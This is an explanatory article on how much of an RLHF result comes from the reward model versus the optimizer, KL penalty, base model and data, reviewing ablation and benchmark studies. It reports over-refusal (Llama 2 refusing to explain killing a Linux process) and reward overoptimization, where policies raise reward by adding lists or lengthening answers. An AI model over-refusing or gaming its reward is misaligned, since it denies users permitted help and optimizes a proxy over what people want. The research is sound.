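# How Much of an RLHF Outcome Is Due to the Reward Model? Separating It from the Optimizer, KL Penalty, Base Model and Data

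## Why is it hard to tell what caused an RLHF result?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

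When an RLHF-trained assistant behaves badly, there are several possible causes. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 chat model became known for refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently treating a request to stop a program as a request for violence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that over-refusal and similar faults could come from a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, a reward model that has overfit its training data, or a failure in optimizing the language model itself. Lambert calls it an "open research question" which error leads to which fault. For the Linux case, Lambert also points to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a deployed model.

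### From examples to a reward model

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, until it answers questions instead of continuing them. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and in RLHF an action is a whole response.

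In the standard setup described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), preference data is then collected by having the fine-tuned model write two responses to each prompt and a judge pick the better one. These judgments are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites annotator agreement rates of 68 percent in an early summarization project and 72 percent for InstructGPT.

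A reward model then learns to predict the picks. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model of preference turns a difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

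Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks the same way as the reference labels. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the maximum accuracy that developers reach in practice at 60 to 75 percent.

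### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to raise the score. Reward alone would make a poor target. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the policy that maximizes it produces only the single top-scoring response, over and over, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

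maximize E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses sampled from the new policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The developer sets the coefficient β before training, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a distribution

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

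where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best possible policy is π* itself. It is the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward over β.

Take the ratio for two responses a and b, and the constant drops out:

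log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Suppose that for some prompt the reward model scores every answer containing a bulleted list 1 point higher than every answer without one. How many more lists does the policy produce?

| Lists under the starting policy | β | Lists at the optimum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 13 points |
| 10% | 0.5 | 45% | 35 points |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
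| 50% | 0.5 | 88% | 38 points |

The reward model is the same in all four rows, but its effect ranges from 13 to 38 points, and no row gives the "true" contribution. The reward enters only as r/β, so doubling every score and doubling β leads to the same policy. A response that the starting policy never writes keeps zero probability whatever its reward. In log-odds, the contributions of the starting policy and the scaled reward add, but the reward's contribution still depends on β, and chatbot evaluations report win rates and percentages. The reward model's share of the result is therefore defined only for a given β, starting policy and measurement scale.

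### What the optimizer adds

The formula describes the target distribution, but real training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between having the wrong target and failing to reach it. A bad reward model causes the first failure, and a bad optimizer can cause the second even if the target is right.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for three optimizers that recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward, reinforces responses that beat the prediction, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares responses within a group, but divides each difference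 from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. That division matters for attribution because it makes the effect of the reward spread (how much the scores vary among one policy's responses to a prompt) depend on the optimizer. If a reward model's scores all double, the signal doubles under RLOO but stays the same under GRPO.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can stop short of the optimum. Its experiments varied β and training time together, and the policy's response to an edited reward model levelled off at about half of what 1/β implies.

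Best-of-n involves no training. It samples n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers often use it as a quick check on a reward model because it removes the effects of the optimizer's learning rate, clipping and instabilities. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

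Both methods can optimize too far against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this without collecting many human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model's scores were the gold reward, and it also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, the score used to optimize the policy. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. However, the gold reward is also a model's output, and the gold and proxy models both had the GPT-3 architecture, so a flaw they shared would not have shown up as a gap between their scores.

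### A causal graph with two traps

Preference data shapes the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy produces the behavior that people see. The optimizer, β and the training prompts also shape the policy. The base model affects both the starting policy and the reward model, because developers build both from pretrained networks, often the same one. The starting policy also affects the preference data, because the fine-tuned model writes the responses that judges compare.

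When a reward model and a policy are built from the same base model, both can inherit its biases, so a match between them doesn't show that the reward model caused the policy's behavior. Suppose a team builds one assistant entirely from Llama, reward model included, and another entirely from Google's Gemma, and finds that the Llama assistant talks more about freedom and success. The reward model might be responsible. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma reward model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer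 had trained both on the same preference data. But Christian and colleagues found the same leaning in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward modeling, so a Llama policy would lean toward freedom even with a neutral reward model. The Llama assistant's behavior matches its reward model's preferences partly because both come from Llama, and comparing the two finished assistants can't show how much.

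In causal inference, such a route from the supposed cause back to a shared ancestor and forward to the outcome is called a backdoor path. Holding the ancestor constant blocks it. Gao and colleagues did this by starting every policy and reward model from the GPT-3 family, so this path doesn't bias their comparisons among reward models. However, their results don't show what happens when the reward model and policy come from different families.

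Comparing runs at equal KL distance, as researchers often do, can obscure the reward model's effect. KL distance measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Unlike β, which is a setting, it is a result of training and depends on the reward model, β, the optimizer and the number of steps. A reward model with widely spread scores may move the policy further in the same number of steps, in which case matching runs on KL distance removes part of the effect under study. Matching also introduces new differences, because a run with a weaker reward signal can only reach the same distance with more steps or a smaller β.

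How two methods compare can depend on how optimization is measured. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning looked slower than best-of-n at both improving and overoptimizing when plotted against KL distance, but the two looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. They noted that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward, which increases KL distance without changing any score. Plotting reward against KL distance is still useful for describing how a run progressed with a single optimizer and fixed settings.

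### Three questions about cause

Defining cause experimentally avoids both problems. The reward model causes a difference in behavior if replacing it, while keeping the other inputs fixed, changes the behavior. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such an action as do(X ← x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. The inputs to fix are the starting weights, the optimizer, β, the prompts and the number of steps. KL distance must be allowed to vary, because replacing the reward model can affect it. Lambert and Calandra had already called for this kind of isolation, warning that without it, reward, evaluations and preference agreement become "contaminated with each other and correlated".

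The experiment by Wang and colleagues on reward-model edits shows how much care it takes to tell what caused a result. They continued training each of six partly trained policies nine times, starting from the same weights and using the same random seed and prompt order. Eight continuations used edited reward models, and one used a placebo, a reward model retrained to reproduce the original's preferences. All nine reward models trained on the same 5,997 pairs, and only the labels differed. They included the placebo because retraining alone may slightly change a reward model.

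Even with cause defined this way, "how much is due to the reward model?" can mean three different questions. A developer deciding whether to ship a new reward model wants to know what the swap would change in this pipeline at this β. The answer is a difference between two outcomes, as in each row of the table above.

How much of the variation across many runs the reward model explains depends on what else varied. Suppose we add to the four settings in the table four matching runs with a reward model whose scores don't depend on whether a response contains lists. Across the eight runs, the choice of reward model accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in how often lists appear, and the starting policy accounts for most of the rest. If the two starting policies produced lists 10 and 12 percent of the time instead of 10 and 50, the reward model's average effect would hardly change, from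 27 percentage points to 25, but its share of the variance would rise to about 71 percent. A study may therefore report a large share for the reward model because it kept everything else nearly constant.

Replacing Llama with Gemma throughout a system changes its behavior through both the reward model and the starting policy. A developer who wants to fix a bias needs to know which one it came from, because retraining the reward model can only remove bias that came from the reward model. The developer can't determine this from the finished assistant's scores. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem with the common practice of judging a reward model by the policy it produces. Everyone cares about the final policy, they note, but testing it cannot distinguish a fault in reward learning from a fault in policy optimization. Their own experiment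 therefore gave every run the same starting policy and varied the reward models.

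## How well does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy trained on it?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, because training a policy on every candidate would take far more compute. This shortcut works only if a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether it does by optimizing policies against many reward models and comparing the results. The correlations they found between accuracy and policy quality range from below zero to 0.94. Much of that variation comes from their choice of reward models, optimizer and benchmark.

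### Reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen and colleagues, whose runs all started from the same policy, also controlled how their reward models differed. They turned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into ten reward models using the same 105,000 or so preference pairs, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated a "normalized drop ratio":

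ratio = (G(proxy-trained policy) − G(starting policy)) / (G(gold-trained policy) − G(starting policy))

G is a policy's average gold reward. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that training on the proxy raised the gold reward as much as training on the gold reward itself, and a ratio below 0 means that it made the policy worse. Across the 90 pairs, the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n with n = 1,280 and 0.61 for PPO with no KL penalty.

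The ninety pairs come from only ten PPO runs, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. One run that went badly would affect 18 pairs, nine in which its reward model is the proxy and nine in which it is the gold reward. The accuracies also repeat, because two reward models agree equally often whichever of them counts as gold. An appendix gives some idea of the noise, because it reports a Spearman correlation of 0.48, not 0.61, for the same reward models with no KL penalty. The correlation there rises to 0.67 at β = 0.05, but the gap of 0.13 between the two zero-penalty figures is about two-thirds as large as that rise of 0.19.

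Random label noise should be the easiest case for accuracy. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with variances σ_g² and σ_z². If selecting responses by proxy reward raises the average proxy reward by 1 point, it raises the average gold reward by

s = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_z²)

Wen and colleagues numerically computed how accuracy relates to s, the share of the gain in proxy reward that is real. The relation also has an exact form, accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π. The real share is 21 percent at 65 percent accuracy, 50 percent at 75 percent accuracy, and 79 percent at 85 percent accuracy. If errors were only noise of this kind, a developer could calculate how much of a gain is real from accuracy alone.

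Their best-of-n results didn't follow this curve. When the gold model was the reward model trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization continued. When it was the one trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, the gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Evidently, even reward models that differ only in random label flips make errors that are more than noise.

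### Picking a response is easier to predict than training

Accuracy correlates most strongly with downstream results in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of n responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.87 between benchmark scores and average results on seven downstream tasks. *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 for 11 reward models choosing among 32 attempts at calling software tools. Averages for the six models that wrote the attempts ranged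 from 0.62 to 0.94.

This is close to what the benchmark itself measures, since in both cases the reward model picks one response from a set that its scores don't affect. With 16 samples, the KL distance from the starting policy is only about 1.8. Malik and colleagues also chose a weaker generator, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses among the 16 that the choice of reward model made less difference. The figure of 0.87 therefore comes from a setting in which the choice of reward model could make a large difference.

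The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their reward models, at β = 0.05, and averaged the scores over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, but trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
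| Two built from a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

In the first row, reward models almost 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies within 1.2 points of each other. The correlation among these nine is −0.26, which is effectively no correlation with so few runs. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, but their policies ended 0.8 points apart. Most of the differences among the nine policies are no larger than repeating one recipe can produce.

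Whether accuracy predicts PPO results in this experiment depends on which runs we count. Across all 17, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and policy performance. The correlation is −0.72 without the three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped preferences as deliberately bad controls. RM-Bench, an older benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge responses independently of style and length, shows a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.85 across all 17 runs and −0.72 without the controls. A very low score is a reliable sign of a poor policy, but among reward models that a developer might seriously consider, higher scores were, if anything, associated with worse policies.

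### The lineage result

The negative correlation comes mostly from the three reward models in the table's last row. They had the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models were all built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers did the later training. Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

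In the experiment, a reward model built from Tulu 3 8B SFT and two built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. The policy trained with the Tulu reward model scored 60.4, and those trained with the Llama ones scored 54.5 and 55.8. Switching the reward model's base model from Tulu to Llama therefore lowered the policy's score by about 5 or 6 points in this pipeline, far more than any difference on the plateau.

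It is less clear that a *mismatch* caused the loss. Every run trained the same Tulu policy, so reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may work badly under PPO whatever the policy. One way to test this would be to train a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model and see whether the ranking reverses. The scale of the scores could also explain the loss, since more widely spread scores push the policy harder at the same β. Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained at β = 0.0325, but they tested only a narrow range of β. They also used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, which excluded those built on other model families, such as Qwen.

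The prompt result has a similar gap, because no run paired Skywork reward models with Skywork prompts. The two reward models in the third row were trained only on Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The Skywork set is also smaller, with 80,000 pairs against Tulu's 270,000. The lower policy scores might come from the mismatched prompts, the Skywork data itself or the smaller amount of it.

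### Picking the best of many runs

For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of hyperparameters. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve with careful tuning and early stopping. But it can hide overoptimization, because a run that reaches 60 and then collapses counts the same as one that reaches 60 and stays there. This choice may explain some of the plateau's flatness. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of training steps and other settings fixed, as a test of the reward model's own effect should.

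Selection matters even more for the well-known claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, October 2024) that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train small, medium and large versions of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they took each reward model at different points in its training, ranging overall from 2 to 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model with intermediate accuracy.

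The best policy would often come from a moderately accurate reward model even if higher accuracy did no harm or helped slightly. Suppose a team trains policies with 20 reward models and accuracy makes no difference. The most accurate reward model will produce the best policy only once in 20 tries on average. The best policy will usually come from a reward model with middling accuracy, because most of the 20 are in that range. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the peak in policy performance would move if they repeated the runs.

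Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent were less than 1 percentage point above those of the best reward models under test. On relevance and completeness, their judgments differ from the reference labels about 30 percent of the time.

Two other things changed along with accuracy. A reward model trained for 2 steps also differs from one trained for 2,000 in how far apart it scores good and bad answers. And Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever the policy's KL distance passed a threshold, so different reward models may have trained their policies for different numbers of steps. They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but the experiment has no condition that would test this. It does support the weaker claim that the most accurate reward model need not give the best policy.

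### How many reward models is enough?

Human votes are a more convincing measure of a policy than another model's scores. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, put policies trained with nine different reward models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They collected 12,190 votes in six days. Every policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on responses to the same 8,000 prompts.

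The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favor the better response in each of a set of pairs and needs no reward scores during training. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 responses from the starting policy. The top-ranked response became the better one in the pair, and the response at a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model, became the worse one. Only the order of the scores could affect the result, and accuracy measures order. Under PPO the spread of the scores matters too, so accuracy is more likely to predict the trained policy in this design than under PPO.

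The reward models' accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the policies' final standing. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model did worst. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with final standing. Reward model size was also a poor predictor. The reward model with 340 billion parameters finished last of the nine, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat its 20-billion-parameter one by 31 points.

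These results come from only nine reward models, so the correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and types of prompt before reporting the strongest correlation. The policies differed only modestly. The best scored 44 points above the worst, which means that people would prefer it about 56 percent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. The accuracy test, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation may be lower for a product with different users.

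Frick and colleagues correctly write that, apart from noise, differences between their policies depend only on the choice of reward model. This makes the study a good test of swapping one reward model for another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the nine reward models came from several developers and also differed in base model, size and training data.

*Personalized RewardBench* shows how fragile these correlations can be. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular user, then used six of them to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO without a KL penalty. They describe this as a strong correlation, and it is higher than the correlations for the two older benchmarks they compared. But with only six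 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The PPO correlation would be 0.90 without InternLM2's smallest reward model, which was the least accurate of the six but gave the second-best PPO policy.

Ma and colleagues defend their ranking by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy estimate precise, but it can't make up for having only six reward models. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs still involve only ten reward models.

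The least encouraging results come from the largest recent test, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO and repeating every combination three times. They chose reward models with widely different benchmark scores, so a narrow range can't explain a weak result. For each policy, the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in gold reward, as scored by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Trends were similar with a different gold reward model and with a GPT model as judge.

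The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes using GRPO to train the same initial policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variance in the resulting policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 percent. A reward model's accuracy depends on the test pairs, and it is most useful when those pairs resemble what the policy will write and what the developer wants from it. Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the test responses also matters: pairs of a top-ranked and a middling response best predicted PPO results, while pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results. They suggest that PPO moves the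 policy further, so its results depend on whether the reward model can still tell good responses from very good ones.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

Better experiments, with more reward models, repeated runs and fixed settings, would fix many of these problems. But however large the sample, the effect of raising a reward model's accuracy by 5 points would still depend on how the developer raised it. Correcting the model's mistakes on math, reducing its bias toward long answers or training it to recognize polite refusals could each add 5 points, but each would change the policy differently.

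In causal inference this is called an ill-defined treatment. For example, people can lose ten kilograms through exercise, surgery or cancer, so it makes little sense to ask how losing ten kilograms affects life expectancy without saying how they lost it.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out a judgment before naming the better response. Their scores were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

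The reward models' written judgments suggest why the outcomes differed. Lai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether the reasons given for each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. In one example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the comforting reply, but does so because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on judgments like that can earn reward by adding lists. On the three benchmarks, the reasons didn't match for 37 to 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 20 to 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. But the comparison covers only two reward models, which also differ in size and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same series as the policy. The experiment shows that policies trained on equally accurate reward models can turn out very differently, but it can't establish that bad reasons caused the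 collapse.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a similar problem. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The report also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily mean better chat performance, and that a reward model's particular weaknesses mattered more.

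Some errors can even help. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with one prompt, in which each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, that determines its probability. During training, a response's logit grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

so a common response with a decent reward can grow much faster than a rare one with an excellent reward. Take the rewards from one of their simulations, 1 for an excellent answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for bad ones, and suppose that the policy starts by writing them 1, 30 and 69 percent of the time. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy fills up with mediocre answers and can stay stuck there for a long time.

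If a different reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the excellent answer's logit grows at 0.020, and the mediocre answer's logit shrinks slightly. The policy then moves directly toward the excellent answer. This second reward model is less accurate, since it scores mediocre and bad answers the same, but it trains this policy better. The same error would make hardly any difference to a policy that almost never wrote the mediocre answer.

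Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking when the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's current average, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. It also gives the same reward model a different score for each policy, so it no longer measures the reward model alone.

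The experiments that support a causal claim are those in which the researchers specified exactly what they changed. Wen and colleagues flipped a known share of labels at random, and Malik and colleagues replaced one base model with another while keeping the reward model's training recipe the same. Another team could repeat both changes. However, random flips reveal little about a reward model that consistently prefers long answers, even if it is as accurate as one trained on randomly flipped labels.

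## What did the RLHF ablation studies compare, and what did they leave confounded?

The studies in the previous section mostly varied the reward model. Other researchers have run ablations, in which they replace the preference data, the optimizer, the reward model and the training prompts in turn, and attribute any change in the outcome to the part they replaced. This attribution is correct only if no confounder, meaning anything else that affects the outcome, changes at the same time.

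### Four parts of one recipe

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four parts of the RLHF pipeline on Tulu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 2. They scored each policy on 11 benchmarks, grouped these into six categories such as reasoning, coding and safety, and averaged the category scores. The starting policy scored 56.8.

They began with preference data, using DPO to train the policy on each of 14 datasets. The best was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs based on GPT-4's ratings of several qualities of each answer. It raised the policy's average score by 4.2 points to 61.0, with larger gains in truthfulness (12.7) and instruction following (8.6). The worst, 34,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, lowered the average to 51.5, mostly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

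The datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote and who judged the answers, and in size, from 7,000 pairs to 500,000. The experiment therefore shows which datasets are good, but not why. One comparison comes close to isolating a single difference, because the prompts and the number of pairs stayed the same. UltraFeedback contains a single overall rating for each answer as well as separate ratings. When Ivison and colleagues picked the better answer by the overall rating instead of the average of the separate ones, the policy scored 60.3 instead of 61.0.

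Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average gain of 0.7. Both methods used the same starting policy and labeled pairs, but PPO also used a separate reward model, fresh responses from the policy and an extra network for predicting rewards. The methods were also tuned separately, which led to three passes over the data for DPO and one for PPO. The 0.7-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of these differences. It also depends on the data. PPO's average gain of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from one Chatbot Arena dataset, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

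They compared reward models of two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They also tried two sets of PPO prompts, the UltraFeedback ones and an equally large set with more math and coding, and ran all eight combinations.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Prompts with more math and code |
|---|---|---|
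| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on the mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on the mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Averaged over the other two choices, the larger reward model raised the score by 0.4 points, while the mixture lowered it by 1.0 and the new prompts lowered it by 0.5. Both reward-model changes had looked more promising in other tests. The mixture raised the 13B reward model's score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback beat its 13B counterpart by 4.2 points when each picked the best of 16 responses, but by only 0.6 after PPO. Most of that 0.6 came from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, where the policy's accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. Prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With a 70B reward model, PPO on GSM8K's own training questions raised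 accuracy from the starting policy's 46 percent to 62 percent.

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important part, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking doesn't show that the reward model matters little, because under PPO, preference judgments reach the policy only through the reward model. The five PPO runs on different datasets each had their own reward model and scored between 55.9 and 62.2. They count this 6.3-point range as an effect of data, though the prompts also changed because each run took them from its own dataset. Their comparison of reward models covers only four, all built from Tulu 2 and all trained at least partly on the best dataset.

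### A different order of importance

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report results for policies trained from GLM4-9B, an open model, using all eight combinations of optimizer (PPO or GRPO), reward model size (9 or 32 billion parameters) and number of responses sampled per prompt (4 or 16). The starting policy averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks, four of them in reasoning, math or coding, and the trained policies averaged between 52.0 and 53.9. Averaged over the other choices, the larger reward model added about 1 point, sampling 16 responses instead of 4 added 0.6, and the two optimizers' scores differed by at most 0.1.

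Hou and colleagues found that the reward model mattered more than the optimizer, while Ivison and colleagues found the opposite. The results are compatible because the two studies changed the optimizer in different ways. Ivison and colleagues replaced a method that learns from fixed pairs with one that learns from fresh responses. Hou and colleagues compared two methods that learn from fresh responses, and they gave PPO the same group-standardized rewards as GRPO, which made the two more alike than usual. The ranking also depends on the test. On AlignBench, a benchmark of chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy.

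Two of the three comparisons are confounded. Hou and colleagues increased the batch size in proportion to the number of responses so that every run would make the same number of updates. Each update in the 16-response runs therefore used four times as much text, and the gain could come from the larger batches or from having more responses to compare on each prompt. PPO and GRPO nearly tied, but only the GRPO runs shrank negative rewards, a fix the researchers added because GRPO was less stable without it. The reward model comparison is cleaner, since both sizes trained on the same data with only minor changes in settings.

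Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. They suspect that inaccurate rewards limit the larger policies' gains. But larger policies probably also start with higher scores, so they have less room to improve, and a training strategy that suits a 9B policy may not suit one 20 times the size. Testing the 200B policy with a range of reward models and learning rates would help distinguish these explanations.

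### Taking a new method apart

Most ablations since then come from papers that propose a method and then remove its components. Some of them deal well with confounding. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model as the policy changes. It also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, which weakens the penalty, so a gain might come from either change. The researchers therefore added a run with the new penalty and the original reward model, and separately tuned the KL coefficient β for ordinary PPO. Tuning raised PPO's gold reward, but not to the level of the new method, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain the whole gain.

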